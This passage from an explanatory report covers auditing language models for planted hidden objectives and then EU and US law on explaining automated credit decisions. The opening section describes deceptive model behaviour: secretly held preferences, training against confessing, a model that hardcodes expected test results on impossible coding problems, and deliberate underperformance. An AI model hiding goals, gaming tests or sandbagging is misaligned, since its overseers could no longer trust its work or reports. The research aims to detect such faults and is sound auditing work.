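Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. In each experiment, their agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the results.

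| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that wrote the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

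The three best tools use only text input and output, although none of them works in an ordinary chat window. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They changed it little for models that had learned from example conversations, and slightly lowered it when the training against confessing was stronger.

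Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as features that people can try to name, helped in some cases. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see features. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. With the text-continuation tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

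Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was close to the actual behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. It had meaningful features to work from but didn't know what fault to look for. The doctors in the pneumonia project had an advantage because they already knew how asthma should affect a patient's risk.

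Some evidence is more favourable to examining internals. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which auditors who could only exchange text with models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including the promotion of an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features whose most typical passages named the dessert, and suppressing the features for each objective stopped the behaviour completely without producing it anywhere else. This result is relevant to the claim about correcting a fault, which reading outputs can do little to support. However, the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the behaviour with prompts that didn't, and an auditor who doesn't yet know the behaviour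 has no such prompts.

*Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after further training. Applied to the model from the 2025 game, this produced words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. The method doesn't require interpreting hidden layers, but it does require a copy of the earlier model, which an outside auditor may not get.

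All of these objectives come from short, narrow extra training, so they may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps in these games would help with behaviour that nobody planted.

A failed search is also weak evidence that there was nothing to find. On the hardest models in Sheshadri's test, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over the tools. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a hidden objective, and one search with this success rate and no false alarms finds nothing, that probability should fall to about 44%.

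## What laws and standards require

Auditors can examine only what lenders and developers show them, which depends partly on the law. A law could require a simple model, a model whose parts make sense, disclosure of the model, or only an understandable account of its results. The main rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require only such an account, and none of the rules discussed here limits a model's size.

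### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects several rights, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

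An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score, which oddly suggested that her credit was very good, and said that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting".

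An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her own score, so the expert's standard was close to Lipton's simulatability. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

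The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

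The Court's main reason was that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. It also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to "useful" information, while the English "meaningful" can imply both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. A correct formula that CK can't understand would therefore not meet the requirement, and presumably neither would an explanation she can understand but can't use to contest the decision.

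The Court's ruling on formulas concerns complex ones. If a lender sent a refused applicant the three-question loan tree, the Court's reasoning would give no ground for objecting, because most people can read that algorithm. The version with V7 is just as small but would probably fail, because the applicant must be able to understand which of her personal data the lender used. A large neural network could pass if the lender found a clear and correct way to explain the network's decision. Simplicity can help a lender comply, but it is neither required nor sufficient.

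Suppose the loan tree rejects an applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, an income of $48,000 and one late payment. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her with a debt ratio of 40% or less, or with an income above $60,000. A regulator could check both statements by running the model again, and could do the same with a neural network. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a network's decision can be very hard, but the judgment doesn't require the smallest change. The applicant would still know little about the rest of the model.

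The words "actually applied" also count against explanations that are plausible but wrong, such as a linear approximation that misdescribes a neural network. The disguised explanations that Zhong and colleagues propose are similarly doubtful, because they can include conditions that played no part in the refusal.

### Trade secrets

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide for themselves what to withhold. The Court ruled that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

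A data protection authority may need the formula that is of no use to CK. The GDPR lets these authorities demand all the information necessary for their work, and it binds their staff to secrecy. An authority could therefore read a small model in full, or test a large one, while the applicant receives a short explanation. The judgment allows the two to receive different information.

### Article 13 of the AI Act

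The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank that buys a credit model from a software company. The article does not entitle the bank's credit applicants to any information.

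The developer must also supply clear instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could create risks, and the measures that help people oversee it. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover its performance for particular groups and its training data. A developer can write most of this documentation without making the model easier to follow. The requirement about design also concerns the model's output. A bank might know that a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk of default, and when not to rely on the score, without knowing how the model calculated it.

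Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by whether the developer and deployer can meet their other obligations under the Act. It doesn't mention parameters, nodes or any other measure of size. A regulator could argue that a model is too opaque for its deployer to use properly, but would need evidence from the model's use, not only its size.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

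Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

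Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, the Article 86 right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a model's score, the applicant could ask how much the score counted. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so somebody in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

The article doesn't limit complexity either, and it requires less knowledge of the model than "right to explanation" might suggest. A bank could explain the model's role without describing its calculations, by saying that the score was one of three factors and that the officer gave most weight to the applicant's debts. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.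 If courts agree, they may require something close to what the Court of Justice required for CK.

### When the two articles apply

EU lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026 with the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but didn't change the wording of either article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the old and new dates.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
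|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 already formally applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

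Under another part of the Omnibus, the Act will generally bind operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 as well as Article 13, so a bank could keep an old, opaque credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR doesn't depend on these dates, so for now it is the firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

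### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

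The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation still required lenders to give the principal reasons as of August 2026. It doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, and it requires little detail, since the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without stating that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

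Of the three senses of "intuitive", the reason has to be meaningful to the applicant but doesn't have to be graspable. She learns which factor counted but not how much it would have to change. "V7" would presumably not be a specific reason, however few questions the model had. The answer the Court of Justice suggested for CK is more demanding, because it includes what would have led to a different result.

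Identifying the principal reason can be difficult even for a simple model. The linear loan score gives −0.1 to an applicant with an income of $48,000, a debt ratio of 35% and two late payments, so the lender refuses her. Which factor counted most depends on whom the lender compares her with:

| Compared with someone who has no late payments and | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt ratio | Points lost on late payments |
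|---|---|---|---|
| an income of $70,000 and a debt ratio of 25% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| an income of $60,000 and a debt ratio of 20% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and the debt ratio in the second, and both correctly describe the same score. A lender using a neural network must also choose a comparison. Because the effect of each factor in the network depends on the others, the lender also needs a post-hoc method to rank them. Different methods could give different principal reasons, and the applicant couldn't tell which was closest to the network's calculation.

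The CFPB had issued guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but this was among the 67 documents that it withdrew on 12 May 2025 (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*). The withdrawn documents also included guidance on the sample forms that lenders use to give their reasons (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The Bureau said that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*).

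Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the rule it explains, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific principal reasons for denying credit. The lender has less official help in working out how to do so, and applicants can expect less help from the Bureau if the reasons are poor.

### Technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to make vague phrases like "sufficiently transparent" precise. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A standard gains this status when the EU publishes it in the Official Journal.

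These standards are late, which is one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) reported in May that three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment and that most of the others were still in preparation. Developers therefore had no harmonised standard specifying whether Article 13 is about the size of a model, the meaning of its parts, or neither.

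Developers can also cite voluntary documents, such as the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, the standard IEEE 7001, or the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST. Following one doesn't by itself create the legal presumption. If a developer claims to follow one, a regulator should ask which edition and which definition the developer used.

### What a developer could satisfy and a regulator could check

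Suppose one developer sells the loan tree that uses V7, and another sells a large neural network that uses only familiar inputs and comes with accurate explanations of its decisions. The network could pass both the GDPR's test and the American one, while the simpler tree would probably fail both unless its developer could say in plain words what V7 measures.

The network wouldn't have to be decomposable in Lipton's sense either, because these laws require only that a person can understand which inputs mattered and how they affected the result. A developer could therefore comply using a model that meets neither definition of transparency.

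| Rule | Who gets the information | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after CK's case | The person affected | Whether the stated change in her data really alters the result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Whether the instructions are complete and the accuracy figures hold up in tests |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Whether records of the decision match the role described |
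| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Whether the reasons are specific and those factors lowered her score |

A regulator could do most of these checks by querying the model and reading records. The model's size would be even easier to check, but no rule in the table limits it. Checking whether explanations are intelligible takes more work. The regulator could test them on a sample of applicants, much as an auditor can test whether a group of readers understands the parts of a model.

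None of these explanations replaces a comparison of outcomes by group, which requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Omnibus eases the rules on using such data. Developers and deployers may process it under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and no other data would suffice, among other conditions.
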